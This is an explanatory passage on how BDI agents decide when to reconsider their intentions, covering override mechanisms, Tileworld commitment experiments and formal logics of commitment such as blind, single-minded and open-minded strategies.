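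In the paper's terms, an agent is being *cautious* when an incompatible option triggers an override and *bold* when it does not. These terms describe single episodes here, but later researchers applied them to agents that reconsider often or rarely. Cariani prefers to call the latter "stubborn". Caution is better for the medicine, where the robot gets 15 instead of 10, and boldness is better for the exam papers and the stationery. This pattern follows Bratman's rule that the gain from switching must outweigh the loss from reconsidering.

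Bratman and colleagues illustrate the same cases with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. She arrives to fix a terminal's display, carrying a replacement cathode-ray tube. If she finds that someone has turned the contrast off, reconsidering is clearly worthwhile, because turning it up is far cheaper than fitting a new tube (1a). If she finds that the old tube is repairable, comparing repair with replacement is complicated, and repair turns out to be only slightly better. She would have done better to fit the new tube and go on to her next job (1b). If the old tube is likely to fail again soon, she reconsiders and still replaces it (2).

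In the other scenarios, she finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind on the site and ignores it. This does no harm if her own tube is the better one (3). If the spare is slightly better, she fits the worse tube, though she would have preferred the spare had she thought about it. She should have deliberated if that would have been easy (4a), but not if it would have kept her from important work (4b). According to the paper, a well-designed agent can end up in 4b without being open to criticism, because deliberating and switching together would have been worse than going ahead.

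### Why the override has to guess

Ideally, the override would always trigger for options like the medicine and never for options like the exam papers or the stationery. Bratman and colleagues say that no architecture can guarantee this, because the robot would have to know what the new errand is worth, which is what deliberation is meant to work out. They add in a footnote that an agent with a perfect override would deliberate only when this led to a worthwhile change, so its designer might as well have it adopt the new option whenever the override triggered, without deliberating.

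Cariani makes both points central to his account. The override must take less effort than deliberation, because otherwise the agent could deliberate from scratch about everything. If checking an errand against the override's conditions took 3 units of effort, the robot would use as much to dismiss the stationery as to deliberate about it. The override must also be an imperfect predictor of what deliberation would decide, since a perfect one would make deliberation unnecessary.

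An agent that can deliberate quickly enough for its task doesn't need both stages and can just deliberate. Cariani thinks considering only such tasks would be a narrow view of planning. His examples of tasks whose options are too open-ended for brute computation are deciding when to move a conversation on from an established topic and planning how to complete a half-written script.

Because the override is imperfect, reducing one kind of error increases the other. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever she sees an alternative to fitting a new one, although she will sometimes deliberate about an old tube and then replace it anyway. A stricter condition would reduce that deliberation but also make her miss some savings. If tubes differ very little, she should ignore spare ones, and she will occasionally miss a better one. The paper suggests that an agent might eventually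 adjust its own override, raising the thresholds when it notices too much fruitless deliberation and lowering them when it notices too many missed opportunities. The second adjustment looks harder, since an agent that never deliberated about an option has little evidence that it missed anything.

The right conditions thus depend on the agent's work and surroundings. The 1988 paper was meant to present a general architecture and does not specify any. It lists the override among the procedures that designers still need, along with ways to detect threats to means-end coherence, propose options, monitor plans as beliefs change and check compatibility. Cariani finds that most later work either did not discuss the content of the override or addressed a slightly different problem instead. Michael Wooldridge's 2009 textbook on multi-agent systems explicitly omits the mechanism from its presentation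 of BDI agents.

### Comparing overall desirability

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, implemented a version of the 1988 strategy and tested it on a simulated grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Their override triggers reconsideration when a new hole's score exceeds the current target's by more than a set threshold. Setting the threshold to minus infinity sends every option to deliberation.

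This takes little computation, because the agent can see the scores. Cariani objects that the rule is too closely tied to the task. For example, an agent with 99 points may want to reach 100 as soon as possible. It is heading for a five-point hole when a one-point hole opens up close by. Filling the near hole would get it to 100 sooner, but under the rule the agent ignores that hole because its score is lower.

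An obvious way to generalise the rule is to replace points with desirability, a number that expresses how strongly the agent wants an option, all things considered. An option would then trigger an override if

desirability(alternative) − desirability(current goal) > *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold. The one-point hole could now trigger it, since an agent in a hurry to reach 100 wants that hole more. Cariani first points out a minor problem. A difference of 20 units of desirability means nothing until one specifies a scale, just as a difference of 20 degrees means nothing until one says whether the degrees are Celsius or Fahrenheit. Setting the threshold relative to a scale solves this.

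A more serious problem is the computation that the comparison requires. If deliberation itself works by comparing desirabilities, the override has to carry out almost all of the deliberation to decide whether to deliberate. The agent also has to work out how desirable an option is overall, which in Tileworld depends on the value of the hole, its distance, the distance of usable tiles and the agent's wider aims. The delivery robot would similarly need the values in the table above before it could decide whether to estimate them.

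### Reconsideration as metareasoning

Another approach treats deliberation as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. The agent decides whether to deliberate by *metareasoning*, or reasoning about its own reasoning. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge combined a BDI agent with Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's decision-theoretic model of when to deliberate. The resulting agent chooses its reconsideration policy while running, whereas earlier designers had fixed the agent's level of commitment in advance.

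The agent must rely on estimates if this is to be cheaper than deliberating. Cariani examines a 2004 model, by the same two researchers and Simon Parsons, in which a Tileworld agent compares two numbers:

*q*₁ = the agent's distance from the hole it intends to fill

*q*₂ = the average distance from the agent to any location on the grid ÷ the estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

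The agent carries on if *q*₂ is greater than *q*₁ and deliberates otherwise. Suppose the agent is 6 steps from its hole and the average distance is 10. If one new hole has appeared, *q*₂ is 10 and the agent keeps going. If two have appeared, *q*₂ is 5 and it stops to deliberate.

Cariani doubts that these numbers are good estimates of how desirable it is to carry on or to deliberate. They don't depend on how many points the holes are worth or on whether the new ones are nearby. The reasons to deliberate may also change during a run, as they would for an agent approaching a target of 100 points.

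Cariani's deeper objection is that calling the comparison metareasoning explains very little. Metareasoning in the strong sense requires a part of the agent dedicated to thinking about its own thought, and this agent only runs a simple test on its surroundings. In the weak sense, any control over when to think counts, so every rule for reconsideration qualifies, and there is no reason to expect the decision whether to deliberate to look like deliberation itself. Cariani therefore prefers Bratman's view that people usually reconsider, or fail to, out of habit.

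This objection concerns how to describe the 2004 model and does not show that the model performs badly. Rough estimates can work well whatever one calls them. Unlike an override, the model can also make the agent look around when many holes have appeared, before any particular hole has come up as an option.

### Comparing single dimensions of value

Cariani wants a rule that is precise enough to implement, does not depend on a particular task, takes almost no computation to run and involves no metareasoning in the strong sense. He breaks desirability down into the factors that determine it, which he calls *determinants*, and lets the override use only those that the agent knows with little or no effort. For the delivery robot, the urgency marked on a parcel and the distance to it would be known determinants. Whether the recipient will be in the office might matter just as much, but the robot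 may have to ask to find out.

An option triggers an override if there is at least one known determinant *dᵢ* for which

*dᵢ*(alternative) − *dᵢ*(current) > *τᵢ*

Each determinant has its own threshold, *τᵢ*. For a determinant like distance, where less is better, *dᵢ* has to give higher numbers to shorter distances. A determinant also counts as known if the agent has a reliable estimate that takes very little effort to obtain. Unknown determinants do not affect the override, although the agent can still consider them in deliberation.

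Cariani allows for two ways of building this. The agent might use the determinants when it deliberates, or it might deliberate with an ordinary utility function and keep a rough model of that function for the override. The idea of a separate model comes from explainable AI, in which one program gives a rough account of the factors behind another program's classifications without influencing them. But if the agent's preferences change and nobody updates the model, the override will keep protecting intentions by standards the agent no longer has.

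The formal version starts from a deliberative state *δ* = ⟨*B*, *D*, *I*⟩. *B* gives the agent's degree of belief in each proposition. *D* is a pair ⟨⟨*d*₁, …, *dₙ*⟩, *h*⟩, in which *h* combines the known determinants with anything else that matters to the agent to give an overall desirability. Cariani leaves open how *h* does this. *I* is the set of options the agent has committed to. Each option *o* has sets of preconditions, *Πₒ*, and consequences, *Kₒ*.

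A *live goal* is a precondition of some committed option that the agent is not yet certain will hold:

live goals = {*φ* : *B*(*φ*) < 1, and *φ* ∈ *Πₒ* for some *o* ∈ *I*}

A *live option* is one whose consequences include a live goal. If the robot is committed to handing over the reagents, being at the chemistry building is a live goal, and taking the courtyard route is a live option.

To define the override options, Cariani has to say which existing commitment each new option competes with. He does so by grouping options into questions. A question is a set of options whose consequences rule each other out, such as the possible answers to "Which parcel should I deliver next?" *Q*(*o*) is the question that *o* answers, and *A*(*q*) is the answer to question *q* to which the agent is currently committed. This gives:

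override options = {*o* : *o* is not live, and *dᵢ*(*o*) − *dᵢ*(*A*(*Q*(*o*))) > *τᵢ* for some *i*}

The robot therefore compares the medicine with the reagents, because both answer the question of what to deliver next, but not with the intention to recharge afterwards. Cariani excludes an option if the agent has no settled answer to the question it addresses, on the grounds that new questions should come up for deliberation in the ordinary way, as they become relevant.

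On this point his definitions are narrower than the 1988 design. The porter's parcel passed the compatibility filter because it fit the robot's plans. Under his definitions, though, collecting the parcel is not a live option, because doing so does not secure a precondition of anything the robot is committed to. It cannot be an override option either if the robot has settled nothing about carrying a second parcel. An agent built from these definitions would need another way to notice harmless opportunities.

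Cariani applies the account to an agent in Tileworld that can see a two-point hole four tiles away and a five-point hole six tiles away. The agent commits to filling the five-point hole, and then a seven-point hole appears. All three holes are possible answers to the question of which hole to fill, so the override compares the new hole with the five-point one. The new hole is worth two points more, so the agent reconsiders if its threshold for points is below two. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case of Cariani's in which points are the only determinant.

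Cariani also returns to the agent with 99 points, this time supposing that it wants 100 and no more. It is heading for a three-point hole ten steps away when a one-point hole appears five steps away. The new hole is worth less, and it may not be close enough to pass the threshold for distance. Cariani suggests making the goal of reaching 100 points a separate determinant. That works, but the account still leaves the designer to choose the determinants and thresholds for each task, even if the formula is the same for all of them. In this case, the need for a new determinant becomes clear only from an example in which the others fail.

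### How the rule can go wrong

An option can be much better than the current plan on one determinant and much worse overall. The seven-point hole will serve as a test if it is far away. A measure of overall value is available from Pollack and Ringuette, who proposed the following score as one way for a Tileworld agent to deliberate:

value of a hole = points ÷ (agent's distance from the hole + twice the sum of the distances from the hole to the tiles needed)

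The five-point hole is six steps away and needs three tiles. If each tile is two steps from the hole, the hole's value is 5 ÷ (6 + 12), or about 0.28. If the new seven-point hole is 20 steps away and also needs three tiles, each five steps from it, its value is 7 ÷ (20 + 30), or 0.14. If the threshold for points is 1.5, the new hole triggers an override. The agent then stops, works out that the new hole is only half as good as its current target, and carries on, which is an example of Situation 2.

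Cariani can accept this result, since he never expected the override to predict deliberation perfectly. The agent considers the bad option and rejects it, wasting only the effort of deliberating. Such false alarms become a problem if they are frequent. On a campus where people mark every parcel urgent, the robot would keep stopping to deliberate. Its designer could raise the threshold for urgency, but could not require a parcel to be both urgent and near, because under the rule one determinant is enough to trigger an override. Adding determinants also adds false alarms. If each of ten determinants independently passed its threshold for 5 per cent of incompatible options, about 40 per cent of those options would trigger an override.

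The rule can also miss a good option that is only slightly better in each of several ways. Suppose a six-point hole appears five steps away and needs three tiles, each one step from it. Its value is 6 ÷ (5 + 6), or about 0.55, nearly twice that of the current target. It beats the target by one point, one step of distance and three steps of total tile distance. If the thresholds are 1.5, 2 and 4, none of these differences is large enough, and the agent ignores the hole. Unless deliberating would have taken very long, this is Situation 4a. This error may be more worrying than a false alarm, because deliberation corrects a false alarm, but the agent never deliberates about an option the override misses.

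A designer could fix this case by adding a determinant that combines the others, such as the formula for the value of a hole. In Tileworld the agent knows all the distances, so the calculation might take little enough computation. Cariani's definitions even allow an agent to have a single determinant, an option's overall desirability. But that would bring back the comparison he rejected for requiring as much computation as deliberation. How much a designer can combine depends on how much computation the agent needs to combine what it knows, and on how often its options are good in one respect and bad in others. Cariani offers no experimental results and calls for simulations to compare his account with its rivals.

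The 1988 override and Cariani's version both respond only to new options, but an agent can have reason to give up an intention even when no alternative has come up. Suppose the chemist goes home early. If the robot treats the recipient's presence as a known determinant, its current delivery scores lower, and the medicine may pass the threshold even if it did not before. But if nobody has told the robot about the medicine or any other errand, the override has nothing to compare with the reagents. The robot will drive on to an empty office unless another process checks whether its plans still make sense, and the 1988 paper left that process for others to design.

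## The Tileworld experiments on how often to reconsider

A robot that checks its plans too rarely may drive on to an empty office, but if it stops to reconsider at every corner, it may never arrive. Experimenters can measure how often an agent should reconsider, and they did much of the early work in Tileworld, the simulated grid on which Pollack and Ringuette tested their override.

The agent in Tileworld moves around a two-dimensional grid, pushing tiles into holes and steering around obstacles. Objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets, even while the agent deliberates. The agent earns points only for holes it fills before they vanish. An agent that commits too strongly walks towards holes that have vanished or passes up better ones, while an agent that commits too weakly lets holes vanish while it deliberates. Both mistakes lower the same score, so the experimenter can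 keep the world the same, change only how readily the agent reconsiders, and measure the effect on the score.

Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy for controlling an agent's reasoning to depend largely on its surroundings. Their initial trials did not show that filtering helped. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack later identified a weakness in the original game that makes this result less surprising. The agent had only one type of top-level goal, filling a hole, and earned the same score however it filled a given hole. This left it very little to deliberate about, so the game was poorly suited to measuring what an agent gains or loses by deliberating more.

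### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the game further by removing the tiles, so that an agent scored by reaching a hole. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long the agent took to plan, and how bold it was. The most cautious agent replanned after every step, and the boldest replanned only after carrying out its whole plan. They measured *effectiveness*, the agent's score as a fraction of the score available to it.

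How often an agent should reconsider depends on how long planning takes as well as how quickly the world changes. Textbooks usually leave out planning time and summarise the results as a rule that bold agents do better in slowly changing worlds and cautious agents in fast ones. The rule is plausible, since a plan goes out of date sooner when the world changes quickly, but a small calculation shows why planning time also matters.

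Suppose an agent reconsiders after every *k* steps, and each reconsideration takes as long as *p* steps of walking. Changes that make its plan useless arrive at an average rate of *λ* per step. A change is equally likely to come at any point between two reconsiderations, so the agent walks about *k*/2 steps in vain before it notices. As long as changes are rare enough that two seldom fall in the same interval, the agent loses roughly

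*L*(*k*) = *p*/*k* + *λk*/2

steps for each step it walks. The first term is time spent thinking, and the second is time spent on dead plans. With *p* = 1, the losses per 100 steps walked are:

| Steps between reconsiderations | One change every 200 steps | One change every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.25 | 25 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 25 |

The best interval is 20 steps in the slower world and 10 in the faster one. In general it is √(2*p*/*λ*), so the best interval halves when the world changes four times as fast, which agrees with the textbook rule. But planning time matters just as much, because an agent that takes four times as long to reconsider should do it half as often. With *p* = 4, the best interval in the faster world is 20 steps, the same as for the quicker agent in the slower world. If reconsidering takes no time, the agent should, by this formula, reconsider at every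 step, however slowly the world changes.

### Reconsidering on particular events

Kinny and Georgeff also tested bold agents that interrupted their plans only in response to specific events, rather than at fixed intervals. Some reacted only when their target hole disappeared. Others also reacted to new holes, either to any new hole or only to one closer than the target. Bold agents became more effective when they noticed that their target had disappeared.

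If the agent sees at once that its plan has become useless, it wastes no steps following it and reconsiders only once per change. The calculation suggests that in the faster world above, such an agent loses 2 steps in every 100, compared with 20 for the best fixed interval. This assumes that noticing the change takes no effort, which is nearly true when the agent can see the whole grid. The delivery robot, by contrast, would have to ask whether the chemist was still in her office, and each enquiry would take time even if nothing had changed.

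Which events trigger replanning also matters. Suppose a new hole appears every five steps and planning takes four steps. An agent that replans whenever a hole appears spends about four-fifths of its time planning, mostly because of holes it will never visit. An agent that reacts only to nearer holes avoids much of this planning, although it still has to compare distances. That comparison serves the same function as the override in the 1988 design.

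### Checking the textbook rule

Schut and Wooldridge ran bold and cautious agents in a similar version of the game, on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The agent could see the whole grid and always chose the nearest hole, and every hole was worth 10 points. They varied the planning time (0, 1, 2 or 4 steps) and the *dynamism*, the speed of the world relative to the agent (from 1 to 80), and ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps in each condition. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 ticks of the world's clock, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 ticks. At dynamism 1, an average hole lasts for 600 of the agent's steps and a new one appears about every 150 steps. At dynamism 28, those intervals fall to 21 steps and about five.

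When planning took no time, the bold agent was more effective up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent was more effective above that. These results fit the textbook rule. When planning took four steps, however, the cautious agent lost the most effectiveness. It planned for four steps after every step it moved, so it moved only about a fifth of the time. It had more reason to replan when the world changed quickly, but replanning left it less time to reach anything.

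It is odd that the bold agent does better than the cautious one when planning takes no time. An agent that can reconsider instantly could always choose the same hole again, so reconsidering should not hurt it. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that it is better to stick with a plan when little is likely to change, but this explains only why reconsidering is unnecessary, not why it does harm. One possible reason is that their agents always go for the nearest hole. A cautious agent may abandon an old hole that will soon vanish for a nearer, new one that would still have been there later. If so, commitment helps the bold agent by making up for a short-sighted way of choosing holes, and an agent that chose better might not need it.

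Pollack's results fit the rule less well. She built a richer Tileworld to give agents more to think about. They had to maintain their fuel supply, could stockpile tiles at particular places, and scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. They could also carry several tiles at once, but a heavier load burned fuel faster. Kinny and Georgeff had modified the filtering of the 1988 design, but Pollack returned to the original version, with its override. She compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination, or 7,854 trials in all.

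In Pollack's Tileworld experiments, the most committed agent did better at every rate of change than the least committed one, which stopped to weigh every change. The difference was statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest rates. It grew as the world sped up, peaked at roughly 0.1 on the normalised scale of effectiveness, and then shrank.

She attributes this to two competing effects. Filtering saves little in a slow world, where an agent has time to consider everything. It saves more as the world speeds up, because more options arrive and the agent has less time for each. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, which makes each missed opportunity more serious. There was no significant difference in the slowest world because scores varied widely, as an agent could sometimes complete every task it met. There was none in the fastest world because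 both agents failed at nearly everything.

Pollack also found that making the agent more committed stopped improving its score beyond a certain point, and that making it less committed eventually stopped lowering the score. A designer may therefore not need to find the exact best setting.

The two studies tested different kinds of commitment, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent never replans before its plan is finished, while Pollack's committed agent rarely reconsiders but has an override that can let an important option through. This override may partly explain why her agent does well in fast worlds. Her agents also had more to deliberate about, which made filtering more valuable. The textbook rule therefore describes how two extreme policies compare when planning takes little or no time, and designers should not apply it to agents that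 take longer to plan or have a good override.

### Letting the agent decide when to reconsider

If the best policy depends on the surroundings, an agent might choose its policy as it goes. In *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, Schut and Wooldridge (2002) review several ways of controlling an agent's reasoning, including *bounded optimality*, which aims for an agent that behaves as well as possible given its computational resources, and *discrete deliberation scheduling*, a model from Russell and Wefald. They had already combined the Russell and Wefald model with a BDI agent, and their Tileworld study compared this *adaptive* agent with the bold and cautious ones.

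All three agents run the same loop and differ only in how they decide whether to reconsider. The adaptive agent first estimates

value of deliberating = (utility of the action it would choose after deliberating − utility of the next action in its plan) − time cost of deliberating

and deliberates if the result is positive. It estimates the first utility from statistics about how the world changes. A full estimate would have to cover arbitrarily long chains of further thought. Russell and Wefald avoid this by having the agent look only one computation ahead and value that computation as though it would act immediately afterwards.

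In Tileworld, this becomes the rule that Cariani criticised. The rule compares the distance to the intended hole with the average distance to any square divided by the estimated number of new holes since the agent last deliberated. Cariani objected that the rule ignores the value of holes, but this matters little here because every hole is worth the same.

The rule makes commitment depend on the length of the plan. Suppose the average distance is 10 and a new hole appears every five steps. The agent then reconsiders after *t* steps if its remaining distance exceeds 50/*t*. An agent that starts 8 steps from its hole never reconsiders. After four steps, it has 4 left and 50/*t* is 12.5. An agent that starts 16 steps away reconsiders after five steps, when it has 11 left and 50/*t* has fallen to 10. Schut and Wooldridge measure commitment as (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the length of the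 plan and *k* is the number of steps the agent takes before replanning. The 8-step plan scores 1, like any plan of a bold agent, and the 16-step plan scores 4/15, or about 0.27.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than its two rivals at every level of dynamism. Its lead over the bold agent shrank as planning took longer, until at four steps the two were about equally effective. Schut and Wooldridge still prefer the adaptive agent in that case because it made far fewer moves for a similar score. This is an advantage if moving uses fuel or wears out parts. If only time matters, the effectiveness score already includes it, and an agent that spends longer planning will naturally move less.

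The adaptive agent became less committed as the world changed faster, which is consistent with the earlier calculation. It also became less committed as planning took longer, which is contrary to it. Schut and Wooldridge explain that the world changes more during a long planning period, so the agent needs to replan sooner. That is a reason to distrust a new plan, but the next plan will be just as out of date when it is ready. Their Tileworld rule also has no term for planning time, although the general formula subtracts deliberation time. Longer planning affects the rule only by letting more new holes appear, which pushes the agent towards reconsidering. The agent's falling commitment may therefore result from the simplified rule and not be good policy. It may also help explain why the adaptive agent lost its lead.

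The adaptive agent beat two fixed policies, always reconsidering and never reconsidering in the middle of a plan. Schut and Wooldridge did not compare it with an agent that reconsidered at a well-chosen fixed interval, or with one that replanned when its target vanished. Either might have been harder to beat. They also told the adaptive agent how often holes appear and kept those statistics constant throughout a run. A designer with the same information could have chosen a good fixed interval in advance. The best argument for deciding at run time when to reconsider is that the world may speed up or slow down unexpectedly, and these trials did not test that.

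Schut and Wooldridge proposed that later agents learn the statistics through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. In a doctoral thesis, Kherrour applies the same method to a related decision, which planning algorithm to run. A neural network monitors a BDI agent's beliefs and intentions and selects the algorithm as conditions change. The agent therefore partly controls its planning time, which the Tileworld experimenters fixed for each run.

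### What a grid with one agent leaves out

Tileworld is deliberately artificial. Pollack describes this as trading realism, at least in the short run, for enough control to experiment systematically. The trials can refute a general claim that stubbornness or flexibility is always better, because one well-measured counterexample is enough. They cannot establish how many minutes a delivery robot should wait between checks, because the crossover at a dynamism of 28 holds only for the hole lifetimes, grid size and method of choosing targets used in the trials.

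Even within Tileworld, it can be hard to tell which feature of the world produces a result. *Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents* criticises test domains, including Tileworld, for having few features that an experimenter can easily isolate and measure. For example, raising Schut and Wooldridge's dynamism makes targets vanish sooner, which makes existing plans less reliable, but it also makes new targets appear more often, which adds opportunities. An agent might need to respond differently to these two changes.

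An agent on a small enough grid may not need intentions. Simari and Parsons's *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* compares BDI agents with Markov decision processes, which model a problem as a set of states, actions, probabilities and rewards. The solution is a *policy* that gives the best action in every state, so the agent can look up what to do instead of deciding whether to think again. On a simplified Tileworld, BDI agents did worse than exact policies where a computer could find them. But the BDI agents could handle larger problems, where they sometimes did better than approximate policies. The number of states grows so quickly with the size of the grid that if each square of a 20-by-20 grid may or may not contain a hole, there are more than 10¹²⁰ possible arrangements. The comparison supports Bratman's view that commitment is useful because agents cannot work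 everything out in advance.

Other benefits that Bratman claimed for commitment hardly appear in the game. No other agent relies on the Tileworld agent to fill a particular hole, so it can abandon one without letting anyone down. In the simplified versions, it also makes no further plans that depend on reaching that hole. The delivery robot does make such plans and has to check them whenever it reconsiders the delivery. If this makes reconsidering take four times as long, the best interval doubles, according to the calculation above. Tileworld scores therefore probably understate the value of stability for an agent whose plans depend on each other.

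Another danger is hard to see in Tileworld: if goals are tied too closely to plans, an agent that drops a plan may lose the goal too. When a Tileworld agent gives up on a hole, the hole stays visible until it vanishes, so the agent can choose it again. It therefore loses little if its program has kept no separate record of the goal. The delivery robot may have no such reminder of a goal it has dropped.

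## Logics of commitment and intention revision

The delivery robot may never recover a goal it drops, so its designer has to decide exactly which events should make it drop one. Since the late 1980s, logicians have tried to state these conditions as formulas.

### Possible worlds

The formulas rely on *possible worlds*. If the robot does not know whether the east corridor is open, it treats two worlds as possible, one with the corridor open and one with it blocked. It believes whatever is true in all the worlds it treats as possible. If the courtyard is open in both, the robot believes the courtyard is open, but it has no belief either way about the corridor.

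A second set of worlds, those that fit what the agent has chosen to pursue, defines its goals. Something is a goal if it is true in all of these worlds. This makes "goal" broader than usual, because a goal can be something the agent does nothing to bring about.

### Persistent goals

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in terms of belief, goals and time. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, wanted to state explicitly when an agent can drop its goals. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, define it in a form slightly different from the one in Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment*. Agent *x* has *p* as a persistent goal, relative to *q*, if

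(BEL *x* ¬*p*) ∧ (GOAL *x* ◇*p*) ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL *x* *p*) ∨ (BEL *x* □¬*p*) ∨ (BEL *x* ¬*q*)] (GOAL *x* ◇*p*))

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", ◇ "at some time from now on" and □ "always from now on". Let *p* be "the reagents are at chemistry". The robot believes they are not there yet and has the goal that they will be. It keeps this goal until it believes that they are there, that they never will be, or that *q* is false. The optional condition *q* is the robot's reason for having the goal, such as that the chemist wants the reagents. Often *q* is that the agent has some larger goal, so the agent drops a subgoal when it drops the goal the subgoal serves. Cohen and Levesque call a commitment without *q* *fanatical*.

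Only the agent's own beliefs can release it from a commitment. If the chemist cancels the order and nobody tells the robot, the robot carries on. If someone wrongly tells it that the reagents have arrived, it may stop.

On this account, for an agent to intend an action is for it to have the persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that it was doing it. If the box slides off the tray onto the right desk, the robot has not done what it intended. It can still give up the intention when it finds the box there, if it held the intention only to get the box to the desk.

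This definition tries to capture the roles Bratman gave to intention, but it departs from his view that intention cannot be reduced to belief and desire. Its appeal is that it keeps the logic simple, with no separate symbol for intending. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out several of Munindar Singh's objections to it. One is that an agent cannot intend to repeat an action it has just completed. A persistent goal must be something the agent believes is currently false, but a robot that has just knocked on the laboratory door believes that it has just knocked, so it cannot intend to knock again straight away. Singh also argued that the theory does not allow an agent to have several intentions at once, and that one of its theorems implies that goals come about even if the agent never tries to achieve them. Creel answers these objections by adding an operator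 for expectations and redefining intention, which loses some of the original simplicity.

Robots that work together need a different rule for dropping a commitment. Levesque and colleagues imagine a convoy in which A leads B until B knows the way home. If each intends only to do its own part, A may discover that it is lost and drive off. Even if neither would desert the other, B might stop with engine trouble and A might conclude that B now knows the way. Under their definition of joint commitment, an agent that privately discovers that the shared goal is achieved or impossible must drop it, but takes on a persistent goal of making this a mutual belief. The definition assumes that the agents can always reach that mutual belief. A robot whose radio fails would need some further condition that releases it from the goal of informing the other.

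### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave intention its own symbol and its own set of worlds. They also made each world a tree with one past and many possible futures, where Cohen and Levesque had used a single line of events. The branches within a world represent the choices open to the agent, and the use of several worlds represents what it does not know.

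*Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* uses the example of Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives who can stand for the House again, run for the Senate or retire. His belief worlds are trees with a branch for each option, and they differ over whether he would win the Senate seat. He has no interest in retiring, so his goal worlds are copies of these trees without that branch. Deliberation then removes all but the best branches from the goal worlds to produce his intention worlds.

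A result is *optional* if it happens on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it happens on all of them. Let *φ* be "the reagents are at chemistry", and let *I* abbreviate INTEND(inevitable ◇*φ*), the intention that they will get there. With → for "implies" and U for "until", the three commitment strategies are:

- **Blind:** *I* → inevitable (*I* U BEL(*φ*)). The agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded.
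- **Single-minded:** *I* → inevitable (*I* U (BEL(*φ*) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇*φ*))). The agent also stops if it no longer believes that success is an option.
- **Open-minded:** *I* → inevitable (*I* U (BEL(*φ*) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇*φ*))). The agent also stops if success is no longer among its goals.

Suppose that three delivery robots, one of each kind, have a bad afternoon:

| Event | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
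|---|---|---|---|
| Builders block the east corridor, but the courtyard is open | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| The chemist cancels the order | Keeps | Keeps | Drops |
| The box falls and the reagents spill | Keeps | Drops | – |
| A clerk wrongly reports that the reagents have arrived | Drops | – | – |

A single-minded robot drops its intention to take the blocked east corridor but keeps its intention to deliver. Rao and Georgeff suggest mixing strategies, for example by making an agent open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such an agent can change its ends but does not reconsider a means while it believes the means is still available.

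It is strange that the blind robot goes on intending to deliver reagents that are all over the floor. The explanation is in two axioms that connect the agent's attitudes. If *α* describes an option, then:

INTEND(*α*) → GOAL(*α*)

GOAL(*α*) → BEL(*α*)

So an agent that intends to achieve something must believe that it can. The blind robot must keep its intention, so it cannot accept that the spill has made delivery impossible. Likewise, the single-minded robot must keep delivery as a goal after the chemist cancels. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff accordingly describe a blindly committed agent as one that denies any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent accepts changes in its beliefs, and an open-minded one accepts changes in both. A commitment strategy therefore limits what an agent may believe and want, as well as when it may drop an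 intention. This coupling is tight, and for the blind agent it works backwards, because the intention makes the agent reject evidence that should lead it to drop the intention.

Another axiom rules out endless procrastination by requiring the agent to eventually give up every intention. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blind agent satisfying all the axioms will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. If its task is impossible, that belief will be false, much like the clerk's report. If the agent's beliefs are also always true, it will actually succeed. But a designer cannot guarantee success by writing down axioms, because if the reagents stay on the floor forever, the robot will violate one of the axioms.

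Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that this theorem and its counterparts for the other two strategies are less useful than one would like. The proofs do not depend on the agent acting on its intentions, and those for single-minded and open-minded agents assume conditions the agent cannot enforce. A further theorem shows that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it only ever does what it intends and its beliefs about reaching the goal survive each of its actions. Rao and Georgeff consider these reasonable expectations in a world without surprises, but Bratman thought agents needed intentions for a world that has them.

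They also say that a single-minded agent with true beliefs corresponds to Cohen and Levesque's fanatical one, but the two respond differently to doubt. Suppose the robot hears that the chemistry building *may* be locked for good. It now considers it possible that delivery is not an option, so it no longer believes that delivery is an option. A single-minded robot therefore drops the intention, while a fanatical one keeps its persistent goal because it does not yet believe that the reagents will never arrive. For a robot that often receives uncertain messages, this difference could matter more than whether it is single-minded or open-minded.

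### Known side effects

Bratman's Strategic Bomber expects to kill children but does not intend to. Logicians usually discuss a milder case, in which a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt. That intention and belief should not commit her to intending the pain.

Cohen and Levesque required every goal world to be a belief world, a condition they called *realism*. It keeps an agent from choosing a future that it believes impossible, but it also makes the pain a goal:

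1. In every world the patient treats as possible, having the filling brings pain.
2. Every one of her goal worlds is a world she treats as possible.
3. She has the filling in every goal world.
4. So she suffers pain in every goal world, and pain is one of her goals.

By the same reasoning, everything she believes is a goal, including that the earth is round.

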